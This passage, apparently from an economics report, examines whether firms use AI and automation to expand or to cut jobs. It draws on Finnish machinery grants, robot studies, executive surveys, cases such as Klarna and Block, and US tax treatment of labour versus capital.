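The example assumes that displaced workers recover only 30 per cent of their income (η = 0.30), but income losses in past layoffs have been smaller. For the men in Davis and von Wachter's study who were laid off in expansions, η would be about 0.75 at first and 0.90 in the long run. At 0.75, the five firms would automate 67.5 per cent of tasks, compared with a best rate of 57.5 per cent. At 0.90, they would automate 69 per cent, compared with a best rate of 65 per cent.

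Those men were looking for work while other employers were hiring. If AI took over the same kinds of work everywhere at once, η could be much lower. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) finds the same automation rates and tax whether η is low because displaced workers crowd each other out of the available jobs or because they lose their skills.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that wages adjust until everybody has a job. Automation then moves tasks to machines without reducing the number of people employed. Lower wages also reduce the gap in the layoff-trap model. If the wage fell from $100 to $60, each firm would save only $30 by replacing a worker. The five firms would automate about 26 per cent of tasks, compared with a best rate of 9 per cent, but everyone who kept a job would earn 40 per cent less.

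Many economists doubt that AI will leave large numbers of people without work. According to Fortune (2026), Tyler Cowen of George Mason University told a conference that AI will change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, though he expects the adjustment to be hard. His colleague Alex Tabarrok told Lichtenberg (2026) that less work could mean a shorter week, longer holidays or a longer retirement. Moving everyone from five days to three cuts total hours as much as dismissing 40 per cent of workers. But a shorter week protects spending only if hourly pay rises, because at the same hourly pay, total wages would fall by 40 per cent too.

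### Governments and central banks

The layoff-trap model has no central bank or government that responds to a slump. A central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending, but it has little room to do so when rates are already near zero, as American rates were for most of the years from 2008 to 2015. Governments can give people money directly. In April 2020 American unemployment rose above 14 per cent, yet total household income went up because federal payments more than replaced the lost wages. High inflation followed, partly because disrupted factories and ports couldn't supply all the goods people wanted to buy. Automation increases what an economy can produce, so extra spending should be less likely to push up prices.

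Extra spending alone, like the basic income, would restore firms' sales, but each firm would still replace 63 per cent of its workers. Spending that creates jobs for displaced workers does more, because it raises η. Insurance against losing a job to AI, such as the scheme Litan proposes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, also raises η. Neither measure would close the gap completely, but the gap is small when most displaced workers recover most of their income.

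Beraja and Zorzi's argument for slowing automation applies even if total spending never falls, because it depends on displaced workers being unable to borrow.

### The American economy in late 2026

Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs together with falling profits, because a technology that only cut costs would normally raise profits. American data show neither. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, Human Resources Director reported, although employers shed 6,000 jobs that month. Corporate profits reached a record share of GDP in the second quarter. In the year to the third quarter, output outside farming rose by about 2.6 per cent, which would be surprising if customers were running out of money. But some of that output went into building AI, so the growth is weaker evidence about household budgets than it would be in an ordinary year.

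Employers cited AI in about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, according to the November version of the paper. That share may overstate AI's role. Brunner (2026), in *The Economics of AI Anxiety*, argues that AI gives companies that overhired during the pandemic a convenient explanation for cutting back.

Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs haven't reached the scale their model needs, and describe the trap as a weakness in the economy that could matter later. They expect it to appear first in industries with many competing firms and suggest watching customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. The damage would be greater if AI displaced well-paid people, because the best-paid fifth of American households account for around half of consumer spending.

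## Results at firms that expanded and firms that cut

Nobody has tested which use pays better by randomly assigning some firms to expand with a new machine and others to cut jobs with it. The closest thing to this ideal experiment is a Finnish grant programme in which officials decided which firms got help to buy machines. Most studies of robots and AI instead compare firms that chose to buy the technology with firms that didn't, and the two groups often differ in other ways.

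### Machinery grants in Finland

Finland's regional development offices use European Union money to help small and medium-sized manufacturers buy new machines. A typical grant is €80,000 and covers 15 to 35 per cent of the cost of equipment such as a welding robot, a laser cutter or a computer-controlled machine tool. The firm chooses the machine and how to use it. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) follows about 2,000 firms that applied between 1999 and 2013, from five years before they applied to five years after.

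The offices turned down about 15 per cent of applications, often for reasons that had little to do with a firm's prospects, such as the year's money having run out or the firm wanting a second-hand machine. Some rejected firms were weaker candidates, so Hirvonen and his co-authors trained software on the officials' written evaluations to estimate each applicant's chance of approval, and adjusted the comparison for it. Approved and rejected firms had been growing at similar rates before they applied. A separate comparison, based on a change in the rules about which firms counted as small, gave similar results.

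Winning a grant raised employment by 23 per cent and revenue by about 30 per cent over the next five years. Revenue per worker, profit margins, wages, the labour share and the average education of the workforce did not detectably change.

The grants created jobs but no measurable productivity gain to share. The firms took on more machinists, welders and machine operators, most of them with vocational training, at much the same pay as before. The owners' extra net profit was worth about €96,000 at a 5 per cent discount rate, and they had received about €70,000 more in grants than the losing firms. The difference is within the margin of error, so the owners gained roughly the value of the grant.

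In the application files, officials recorded what each firm planned to do with its machines, and the plan was binding because the office repaid only the costs listed in it. Hirvonen and his co-authors could classify the aims of 1,805 firms from these files. About 74 per cent planned to expand, 31 per cent to introduce new products and 30 per cent to improve quality. Only 14 per cent mentioned saving labour or making it more productive, and fewer than 5 per cent planned to do either without also changing what they made.

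Applicants might have written "expansion" because they thought officials would like it. But 708 of the firms had also answered a confidential European innovation survey unconnected with the grants. In that survey, 43 per cent rated solutions for particular customers as a highly important aim, and 21 per cent rated lower labour costs that highly. Cutting labour costs mattered to more firms than the applications suggest, but to only about half as many as customer solutions did.

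One grant winner makes pistons for industrial engines. It bought a robotic arm, a machine tool, a measuring device and design software, and the arm took over some tasks that people used to do. Its chief executive said the old equipment couldn't make the larger, lighter pistons customers now wanted. The firm has few competitors for each type of piston, but each type has few buyers, so the firm would not sell many more by lowering its prices. It grows by designing new types instead.

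This is good evidence that firms with a free choice often use labour-saving machines to expand, but much weaker evidence that expanding pays better than cutting, because hardly any of these firms tried to cut. Those that mentioned only labour savings added fewer jobs than the rest, but the group is too small for a precise estimate. Hirvonen and his co-authors warn that their results may not apply to mass production. Most of the firms made specialised goods in small batches, which gave them some control over their prices. After a grant, the average price of their products rose by about 30 per cent and they sold fewer units, which would fit a move to better products, though the price data are patchy.

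### Robots and the rivals of firms that buy them

The Finnish study compares firms with one another, so it could miss job losses at competitors. This problem may be smaller because officials sometimes rejected applications they thought would distort local competition. Robot studies, which track competitors directly, find large job losses at those firms.

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) compares 598 French manufacturers that bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015 with about 55,000 others. The buyers were only 1 per cent of firms but employed 20 per cent of manufacturing workers. Their total hours of work grew by about 11 per cent more than other firms', and their value added per hour by about 10 per cent more. Their hourly pay rose by less than 1 per cent more, and their labour share fell by 4.3 percentage points.

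Workers at these firms got a much smaller share of the gain than employees at American firms with valuable patents did. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo calculate that pay rose by about 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in output per worker, compared with about 0.35 per cent in research on patents. They expected the smaller share because a robot does work that an employee used to do, so the firm needs each employee less. When they gave larger firms more weight, the small pay rise disappeared.

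Firms competing with robot users lost business. When the share of a firm's competition that used robots rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by about 2.5 per cent. In an industry with average adoption, hiring by robot users raised employment by 0.7 per cent, but losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9 per cent, for a net fall of 3.2 per cent. This calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

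| Robot users compared with other firms | Jobs at robot users | Jobs at competitors | Jobs in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2010–2015 | +11% (hours) | −2.5% for each 10 points of competitors' adoption | −3.2% |
| Spain, 1990–2016 | +10% | −10% as robot users go from none to half of sales | – |
| United States, 2010–2022 | +15% | Fell | About the same |

The Spanish figures for robot users come from Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2019), who also find that output rose by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and that labour's share of costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. VoxEU's *Robots and firms* gives their estimate for competitors. The American figures come from *Robots and Work*, which compares factories with others in the same industry and local labour market.

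By the definitions used here, most of these robot users made excellence-maximising use of the technology, because they produced more with a larger workforce. Their managers can truthfully say that their companies added workers, but the people who lost their jobs worked at other companies.

### Firms that were already growing

Suppose one repair shop wins a contract that doubles its work. It hires 10 people and spends some of the extra income on a new automation tool. A second shop wins no contract, hires nobody and buys nothing. Someone comparing the two shops could wrongly credit the tool with the 10 jobs that the contract created.

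*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) covers French manufacturing between 1994 and 2013. Relative to their earlier levels, firms that imported robots employed about 11 per cent more people afterwards than comparison firms did. But they had already been growing faster for the five years before they bought a robot. After the purchase, their lead in employment growth disappeared, while their value added per worker kept rising.

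To isolate the effect of automation, Bonfiglioli and her co-authors needed to know which firms were likely to adopt robots regardless of changes in their sales. They measured each firm's exposure at the start of the period by combining how many of its workers did jobs that robots can do, such as welding and painting, with how common robots were among other firms in its industry. A maker of car parts with many welders was highly exposed, while a winemaker was hardly exposed because winemakers seldom used robots. The more exposed firms were more likely to import a robot later.

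Exposure to robots reduced employment. Being in an industry well suited to robots, rather than a poorly suited one, lowered annual job growth by 0.36 percentage points more at firms with many replaceable workers than at firms with few. Over 10 years, that adds up to 3 to 4 per cent of jobs. The loss was somewhat smaller where demand was more elastic, in line with the elasticity rule, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

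This method handles the problem of growing firms better than a simple comparison does, but most of the job loss it measures happened at firms with no recorded robot imports. Only about 2 per cent of the firms imported robots, and the estimated loss is the same when those firms are left out. Bonfiglioli and her co-authors point out that some firms bought robots from French suppliers, which customs records would miss. The exposed firms could also have lost orders to competitors that automated. The job losses are also no longer statistically significant when the measure covers a wider range of lifting, handling and welding machines, or when it uses American data on robots.

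The wider measure may help explain why the results differ from those in Finland, where the grants paid for many kinds of machine and jobs grew. But Hirvonen and his co-authors also found job growth among grant winners that bought robots. The kind of firm probably matters too. A firm that makes short runs of specialised parts can use a robot to make something new, while a firm that mass-produces one standard part mostly needs it to make that part more cheaply.

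### AI and company growth before ChatGPT

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied 1,993 American listed companies outside the technology industry from 2010 to 2018. They measured a company's investment in AI by the share of its employees whose résumés mentioned skills such as machine learning. Companies where that share rose by one standard deviation more than at others had 19.5 per cent higher sales growth over the eight years, 18.1 per cent higher employment growth and a 22.3 per cent larger rise in market value.

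The growth came from new products. Companies that invested in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, but not more patents on production methods. Sales and employment rose by nearly the same percentage, so sales per worker didn't change. Shareholders and the people the companies hired gained. As in Finland, the companies expanded but had little productivity gain to pass on as higher pay.

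Growing companies may adopt more AI because they have more money and more reason to spend it. Larger companies and those with more cash did invest more. But Babina and her co-authors found that companies that later invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and that the extra growth appeared two to three years after the investment. The results held after the researchers accounted for spending on robots and other information technology.

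Their most persuasive test compares companies by the universities they had already been hiring from. Some universities were strong in AI research before businesses wanted it, and later produced many graduates with AI skills. Companies with existing hiring ties to those universities could recruit AI specialists more easily, for reasons unrelated to how well their products were selling in 2015, and they grew faster. The universities might also have supplied better graduates of other kinds, but the result held after Babina and her co-authors controlled for each university's ranking and its general strength in computer science.

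Some doubt remains about the size of the effect. Only 0.29 per cent of employees at listed companies worked on AI in 2018, so very few people would have to account for much of the growth. Babina and her co-authors reply that inventors and chief executives are also few, yet they affect company performance. The sample includes only companies that had employees in both 2010 and 2018, so it leaves out any that invested in AI and failed.

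Growth was also much stronger at companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Those industries still gained sales and jobs overall, unlike the French industries that bought robots. However, the figures cover only listed companies, so they would miss losses at small private rivals. Morse and Nain (2026) likewise find that employment rises at firms whose inventions draw on AI, and that automation is not the main reason.

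These results are about an earlier kind of AI. Before 2018, a company usually needed its own specialists to build a system that predicted, for example, which customers would buy. Companies can now rent an AI system that answers customers or writes code, so replacing a worker costs far less than it did in Babina's data.

### What finance chiefs reported in 2025 and 2026

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American finance executives in late 2025 about how much AI had changed their companies' revenue and employment. They calculated from the answers that AI had changed revenue per worker by about 0.6 per cent in 2025. The executives expected a change of 1.8 per cent in 2026.

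They also asked why each company was investing in AI, and compared gains at companies that rated a reason very or extremely important with gains at companies that didn't.

| Reason for investing in AI | Extra gain in revenue per worker, 2025 | Expected extra gain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or improving products | +0.8 points* | +1.2 points* |
| Reaching or serving customers | +0.8 points* | +1.1 points* |
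| Producing more efficiently | −0.2 points | +1.0 points* |
| Reducing labour costs | +0.2 points | +0.4 points |

Companies that wanted AI for new products or more customers reported larger gains than others, while companies that wanted it to save on labour did not. This is a little surprising, because a company that cuts staff and keeps its sales raises its revenue per worker. It may mean that few of these companies had cut many jobs yet.

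The survey is still poor evidence that expansion is more profitable. Revenue per worker leaves out savings on rent, materials and outside contractors, which may be the main benefit for a company cutting costs. The executives judged for themselves how much of the change was due to AI. Companies with promising products also have more reason to invest in them, so again expansion may not be what caused the gains. All the reasons together, along with the company's broad sector, explained only 6 to 13 per cent of the variation in gains.

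Executives at large companies expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7 per cent in 2026, while those at smaller companies expected a slight increase. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers imply a loss of about 500,000 jobs, or less than 0.4 per cent of the total, with a margin of error from about 260,000 to 740,000. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026), which summarises the March version, reported little evidence of past or expected job losses from AI. The May revision reports a small net decline.

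In a larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 90 per cent reported that AI had had no measurable effect on employment so far, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), senior executives expect AI to reduce employment, while employees expect AI to increase it by 0.5 per cent over three years.

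### Savings, revenue and announced layoffs

Nearly all of the 22 AI applications in the Belfer Center interviews saved labour. About 64 per cent made a process faster, 41 per cent improved quality, 36 per cent let the firm handle more work without a matching rise in costs, and 36 per cent added a new product feature or capability. The interviewer discussed only applications that the executives considered successful, and didn't ask what any of them cost or earned.

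A survey that the consulting firm Deloitte published in January 2026 found that 40 per cent of companies had reduced costs with AI and 20 per cent had increased revenue. Deloitte didn't report the size of these gains, so the survey doesn't show which group gained more in total. If 40 companies each saved $1 million and 20 each earned an extra $3 million in profit from new sales, growth would have produced the larger total gain. The survey also covered every kind of AI, including older systems. Cost savings tend to arrive sooner than new revenue, because a company can stop paying for work in a month but may need years to develop a product and find buyers.

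In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, about 39 per cent of companies said AI had raised their operating profit, usually by less than 5 per cent. Depending on the department, 12 to 22 per cent had cut staff where they used AI, and 5 to 15 per cent had added staff. Between 25 and 39 per cent expected to cut staff in the coming year.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the layoffs that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 55,000 job cuts in 2025, or 5 per cent of the total and roughly one American job in 2,900. In January and February 2026 they blamed AI for 12,304 cuts, or 8 per cent. Over the first nine months of 2026, the share was about a fifth.

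These counts depend on what employers choose to say. They overstate AI's role if companies that overhired during the pandemic blame AI for their layoffs, and they miss jobs lost when companies stop replacing people who leave, because companies don't announce this. Some cuts, such as Block's, come before AI has taken over the work, so the counts partly reflect what managers expect AI to do.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank, Salesforce and Block

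Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched an AI assistant for customer service with OpenAI in early 2024. In its first month the assistant handled two-thirds of customer chats, which Klarna said was equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers got an answer in under two minutes instead of 11 and were just as satisfied. Many of the agents it no longer needed worked for outside contractors, so its own headcount had never included them. Klarna also largely stopped hiring, and its own workforce fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 2,907 by November 2025, mostly because it didn't replace people who left.

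In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna partly reversed course, recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. By November its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, and Klarna put the saving at $60 million.

Klarna's average cost per employee rose from $126,000 in 2022 to $203,000 in 2025 as its workforce shrank, and Siemiatkowski had promised staff a share of the savings from AI. Part of the increase may reflect lower-paid people leaving rather than raises. Revenue more than doubled over the period. If revenue is a fair measure of output and technology accounts for the whole gain in revenue per employee, Klarna used a little over a third of the freed hours for growth and cut the rest. It still lost $95 million in the third quarter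 of 2025, largely because it set aside money for possible bad debts as its lending grew.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI voice system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cut, apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs, and let the 45 workers choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave. The sums were small for a bank that had just reported an annual profit of about A$10 billion, so the case is not evidence of whether cutting jobs pays. It does show that a firm can misjudge how much work a system has taken over, a mistake these workers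 had a union to challenge.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, cut jobs in one department and tried to expand in another. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. He said the agents were handling about half of customer conversations, with satisfaction scores similar to those for human staff. The company said it had moved hundreds of the support staff into sales and other work, so not all of the 4,000 were laid off. Benioff also said that over 26 years Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers because it lacked the staff, and that AI agents were now contacting them.

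Salesforce's revenue grew by about 10 per cent to roughly $41.5 billion in the year to January 2026, partly because it bought another software company. Its annual accounts don't separate what it saved on support from what its AI sales agents brought in. Salesforce also sells its AI agents to other companies, so its reports of how well they work are partly advertising.

Block made its whole cut at once, before it had the gains it expected from AI. When Jack Dorsey announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, the company's gross profit had grown 17 per cent in 2025. It forecast growth of 18 per cent for 2026 with little more than half the staff. Block therefore expected to keep growing at about the same rate and to raise profit by lowering costs. If AI can do the work, this is a clear case of using it to cut costs. However, Block's workforce had grown from about 3,800 at the end of 2019 to about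 13,000 at the end of 2023, so some of the jobs may have been unnecessary even without AI.

Block offered American staff 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, so someone with five years at the company would get 25 weeks, or about half a year's pay. The men in Davis and von Wachter's study lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings even when unemployment was low. If Block's former staff do about as badly, severance would cover roughly a third of the loss for someone with five years' service. Software workers may recover faster than those men did, though that would be harder if employers hire fewer people because of AI.

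### Share prices and employees' attitudes

Block's shares jumped after its announcement, but most companies that blame AI for layoffs see no such gain. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the accounting researcher Mark Ma describes a study of hundreds of AI investments and layoffs that American public companies announced over five years. The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and for more than half of them it was negative or negligible. Announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rose together, and some companies cut jobs first to free up money for AI.

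A reaction near zero doesn't prove the cuts were worthless. Investors may have already expected them, or taken the announcement as a sign of weak sales, which would offset the value of the savings. But if investors generally believed that replacing staff with AI was an easy way to raise profits, the average reaction should have been clearly positive.

Ma thinks that workers' fear of losing their jobs cancels out part of the gain from AI. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Companies whose employees were more positive about AI had higher productivity. He thinks this is because AI saves much time only when people use it willingly, and they are less willing when they expect it to replace them.

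The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and causation could run the other way. Employees at a badly run company may be gloomy about AI along with everything else, and a company that is doing well can more easily reassure its staff. Ma also concludes that layoffs are "self-defeating", but a share-price reaction of zero would suggest only that they neither help nor hurt on average.

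Forbes' *The Companies Winning With AI Aren't Replacing Workers* (2026) reports a similar argument from the Oxford professor Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, who thinks companies that use AI mainly to cut staff will lose the judgment, creativity and knowledge of the business that they need to grow. Klarna's experience only partly fits this view. It went back to hiring human agents, but its revenue more than doubled while its workforce shrank by nearly half.

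## Why managers choose to cut jobs, and proposals to change their incentives

Klarna, Salesforce and Block all cut staff while their businesses were growing, so falling demand can't be the only reason firms use technology to cut jobs. The simplest explanation, which no study has ruled out, is that cutting jobs was more profitable than expanding. But managers might also cut jobs when keeping the staff would have earned the firm more or been better for society as a whole. Economists have good data on one possible reason for this, the tax system, and some data on another, investors' reactions. Their claims about managers' motives and AI developers' plans are mostly judgement.

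### Savings are easier to count than quality

The repair shop's owner earns $1,300 more a day from doing twice as many repairs (use B) and $800 more from dismissing half the staff (use A). Before buying the tool, the owner has only forecasts of these gains. The $1,000 saving on wages in use A is nearly certain, while the extra $2,000 of sales in use B depends on future customers. If a cautious accountant counts all the costs but only half of the forecast extra sales, use B seems to add just $300 a day. Use B would look more profitable than use A only if the accountant counted more than three-quarters of those sales.

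Committees that approve spending on computer systems often include people from the finance department. Research cited in the Belfer Center paper found that their presence leads firms to justify the spending at least partly by cost savings, even when executives expect the main benefit to be something else. James Kaplan, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, said in 2023 that savings on computing alone don't justify moving to cloud computing, but that the case for speed and new products is harder to make inside a company.

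Some of the firms in the Belfer Center interviews had gains of this kind. One large professional services firm uses AI to value businesses that its clients might sell, and a valuation now takes a day or two instead of two weeks. The valuation brings in little extra revenue, but finishing it quickly makes the firm more likely to win the well-paid consulting work that follows if the client decides to sell. Accountants cannot identify which of those later contracts the firm won because of the AI. Even firms that report a return may be guessing. In a Wharton School survey from October 2025, 74 per cent of companies said that generative AI had paid off, but one of the survey's authors said in an interview that the answers reflected the "vibe" more than an objective financial measure.

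The remedy is for firms to measure quality and sales as carefully as they measure hours. The repair shop could record how many repaired machines come back within three months, how many customers return and how many people it turns away. It could also give the tool to half its workers at first and compare the two groups on these measures. Such records cost money, and staff may learn to improve the score without improving the work. The records would also leave out the value that customers keep in use C.

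This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of 30 interviews and research on older computer systems. This evidence doesn't show how often firms turn down a profitable expansion because they can't count the benefits.

### Investors and executive pay

In the past, a company's share price tended to rise when it attributed layoffs to a strategic reorganisation and to fall when it blamed declining sales. Fortune (2025) reports that this has changed. Goldman Sachs analysts found that most of the recent increase in layoffs came from companies that gave reassuring reasons such as automation, yet their shares fell by 2 per cent on average.

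The American broadcaster CNBC counted 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. According to *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), a report on the count by the Taiwanese site TechNews, shares in 13 of them (56 per cent) had fallen, by an average of 25 per cent. Shares in the other 10 would have had to rise by an average of 32.5 per cent for the whole group to break even. The report also cites Gartner research, which found that layoffs do not improve the return on a company's AI investment.

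These price changes are not adjusted for other things happening to the same companies. Briefs, a business newsletter, cites tariffs, the cost of the Iran war and the end of pandemic over-hiring. It also quotes Ally Warson, a partner at the investment firm UP.Partners, who told CNBC that companies blame layoffs on whatever is in the news. Investors call this "AI washing". A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to tell the Department of Labor how many jobs they had cut, filled or left empty because of AI. Investors could then check companies' explanations, though the bill would not change what a firm gains from cutting jobs.

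These figures, and Ma's finding that the average reaction was close to zero, suggest that investors do not generally reward AI layoffs. Managers may still hope that their shares will jump as Block's did. Some may also be responding to their boards, since several executives in the Belfer Center interviews said that pressure from boards, clients or competitors had left them no choice but to adopt AI.

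Executive pay could encourage job cuts even if the share price doesn't rise on the day a company announces them. Large American companies pay their chief executives mostly in shares that they can sell only after a waiting period, when the shares "vest". In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that growth in research spending slowed when more of a chief executive's shares were vesting. Research lowers profit now and raises it later, as does retraining staff for better work. But growth in equipment spending slowed too, so short-term pay may also discourage firms from buying machines. The study wasn't about layoffs, and the link from executive pay to job cuts remains a conjecture.

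The usual remedy is to make executives hold their shares for longer. If dismissing staff raises profit this year but loses customers two years later, an executive who can't sell for four years bears part of that loss.

### Staff who are easier to replace

Workers who are expensive to replace can ask for higher pay, so a tool that makes them easier to replace can raise profit without raising output. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think some managers choose technology for this reason.

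They add that automation strengthens managers' bargaining position in a conflict with a union and may help them get rid of the union. A tool that made employees' skills more valuable would weaken managers' position.

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described two ways engineers could automate a machine tool in the 1940s and 1950s. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, programmers in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved knowledge, and therefore power, off the shop floor. However, the US Air Force paid for much of the development of numerical control, which could produce complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could cut by hand.

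Managers' motives are hard to infer from statistics. Acemoglu and Restrepo found some signs that firms first automate the jobs that pay well above what their workers could earn elsewhere, but an owner who only wanted to save on wages would choose the same jobs.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest three remedies. Workers should have a say in how firms use AI, through unions and other organisations. Safety rules could limit intrusive monitoring, such as the system that the call-centre company Teleperformance uses to watch staff in Colombia through cameras in their homes, which sends managers screenshots of possible breaches. The law could also give people rights over the expertise that companies use to train AI. If the software company in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study had owed its best agents a fee for learning from their conversations, copying their skill would have been less profitable.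 But an employer could ask staff to sign away such a right when they take the job, so it would help most where workers already have some bargaining power or the law forbids them to give it up.

### Taxes on workers and machines

Suppose someone is willing to do a job for $100 a day after tax. If taxes take 25.5 per cent of the wage, the employer has to pay $134. A machine uses $100 a day in power, upkeep and wear to do the same job, and its investors want a return of $20. With a 5 per cent tax on that return, the machine costs $121, so the employer buys it.

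The $34 of tax on the wage isn't a cost to the country, because the government receives it. If the worker stays out of work, the country has used $120 of resources to save $100 worth of the worker's time. If the worker finds another job that pays $134 before tax, nothing is wasted. The argument therefore depends on automation reducing the total amount of paid work.

The tax rates in this example come from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which estimates that the US taxes labour at between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax law. About half of that fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

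By their calculation, the best rates for the economy would instead be higher on capital, at about 27 per cent, than on labour, at about 18 per cent. Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to those rates would reduce the range of tasks that firms automate by about 4 per cent, raise employment by 4 per cent and raise the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. The gain in living standards would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.4 per cent of consumption, partly because people would give up free time to do the extra work.

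Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose taxing the hiring and training of workers at the same marginal rate as purchases of equipment and software. This might do less than it seems to, because a tax on capital applies only to the investors' return. Raising it to 25.5 per cent would increase the cost of the machine in the example only from $121 to $127, and the worker would still cost $134. At the rates that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo prefer, the machine would cost $127 and the worker $122, so the worker would keep the job. Most of the change comes from the lower tax on wages.

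Congress went in the other direction in 2025. Firms could immediately deduct only 40 per cent of the cost of equipment and ready-made software that year, and the share was due to fall to 20 per cent in 2026 and zero in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently restored it to 100 per cent. The Act also lets firms immediately deduct the cost of research, including software they write themselves, which they previously had to spread over five years. *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, gives the effect on new investments by corporations. The rates are the share of an investment's return that goes in tax, and a negative rate is a subsidy.

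| Type of investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% |

The Belfer Center paper argues that the law deepened the bias towards technology and did nothing comparable for investment in the workforce. The table partly contradicts this. Firms could already deduct spending on their workers' skills at once, and the law brought software down to the same rate. But it widened the gap between software and ordinary wages, which are still subject to payroll and income tax. The paper considers the politics unfavourable to reform.

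The law's effect on what firms buy is probably modest. An immediate deduction saves the same total tax as a slow one, but sooner. A firm that buys $100,000 of software saves $21,000 in tax today if it deducts the full price at once. If it spreads the deduction over five years, it saves $4,200 a year, which is worth about $19,100 today at 5 per cent interest. The difference is about 2 per cent of the price. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the new deductions lowered the cost of using business capital by 2.3 per cent, enough to raise investment by about 1.4 per cent.

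### Disagreements about the tax argument

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* appeared with comments from other economists, who accepted that taxes on capital had fallen but doubted some of the conclusions. Eric Zwick of the University of Chicago argued that the paper underestimates how strongly people cut back on saving and investing when taxes rise. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo assume that capital falls by 0.65 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in the share of the return that investors keep, while Zwick cited estimates between 6 and 14 per cent. Robert Hall of Stanford suggested that if capital responded without limit, the best tax rate on it would be around 10 per cent, the rate the United States charged in the 2010s, instead of 27. Acemoglu replied that one firm may attract capital easily while the country's total savings respond much less.

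Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wanted direct evidence that firms automate more where taxes favour it. The evidence on earlier tax breaks is mixed. Zwick noted that in the firms and places that benefited most from faster deductions, total pay rose and employment rose or stayed the same. In one study the firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. The tax rates are well measured, but the job losses they cause are mostly predicted by the model.

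Lawrence Katz of Harvard raised the concern that a country that discouraged automation could lose jobs to countries that didn't, since in France automation increased employment in industries that competed internationally but not in others. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo suggest that if Congress can't reach the best tax rates, it could add a tax on automating tasks that machines do only slightly more cheaply than people. Katz doubted this proposal too. Like any tax on automation, it would require officials to tell which software replaces workers. He thought subsidising the wages of workers at risk would be more practical.

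In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Garrett Watson rejects the idea of a bias. He works for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours letting firms deduct investment immediately. He points out that firms have always been able to deduct wages immediately, so letting them do the same for machines treats the two alike. That is true of the tax on company profits, but the worker in the example also pays tax on the wage, while the investor's ordinary return is nearly untaxed. The employer's choice depends on the combined cost.

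Watson also cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that taxes on labour were only slightly higher than taxes on capital in 2018. Those are averages over all capital, including old buildings and very profitable companies. Watson himself distinguishes these averages from the tax on one more machine, which is what matters to an employer deciding whether to buy it. His stronger point is that cheaper investment can raise wages by making workers more productive, which happens when the machine helps people instead of replacing them.

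### What AI developers build

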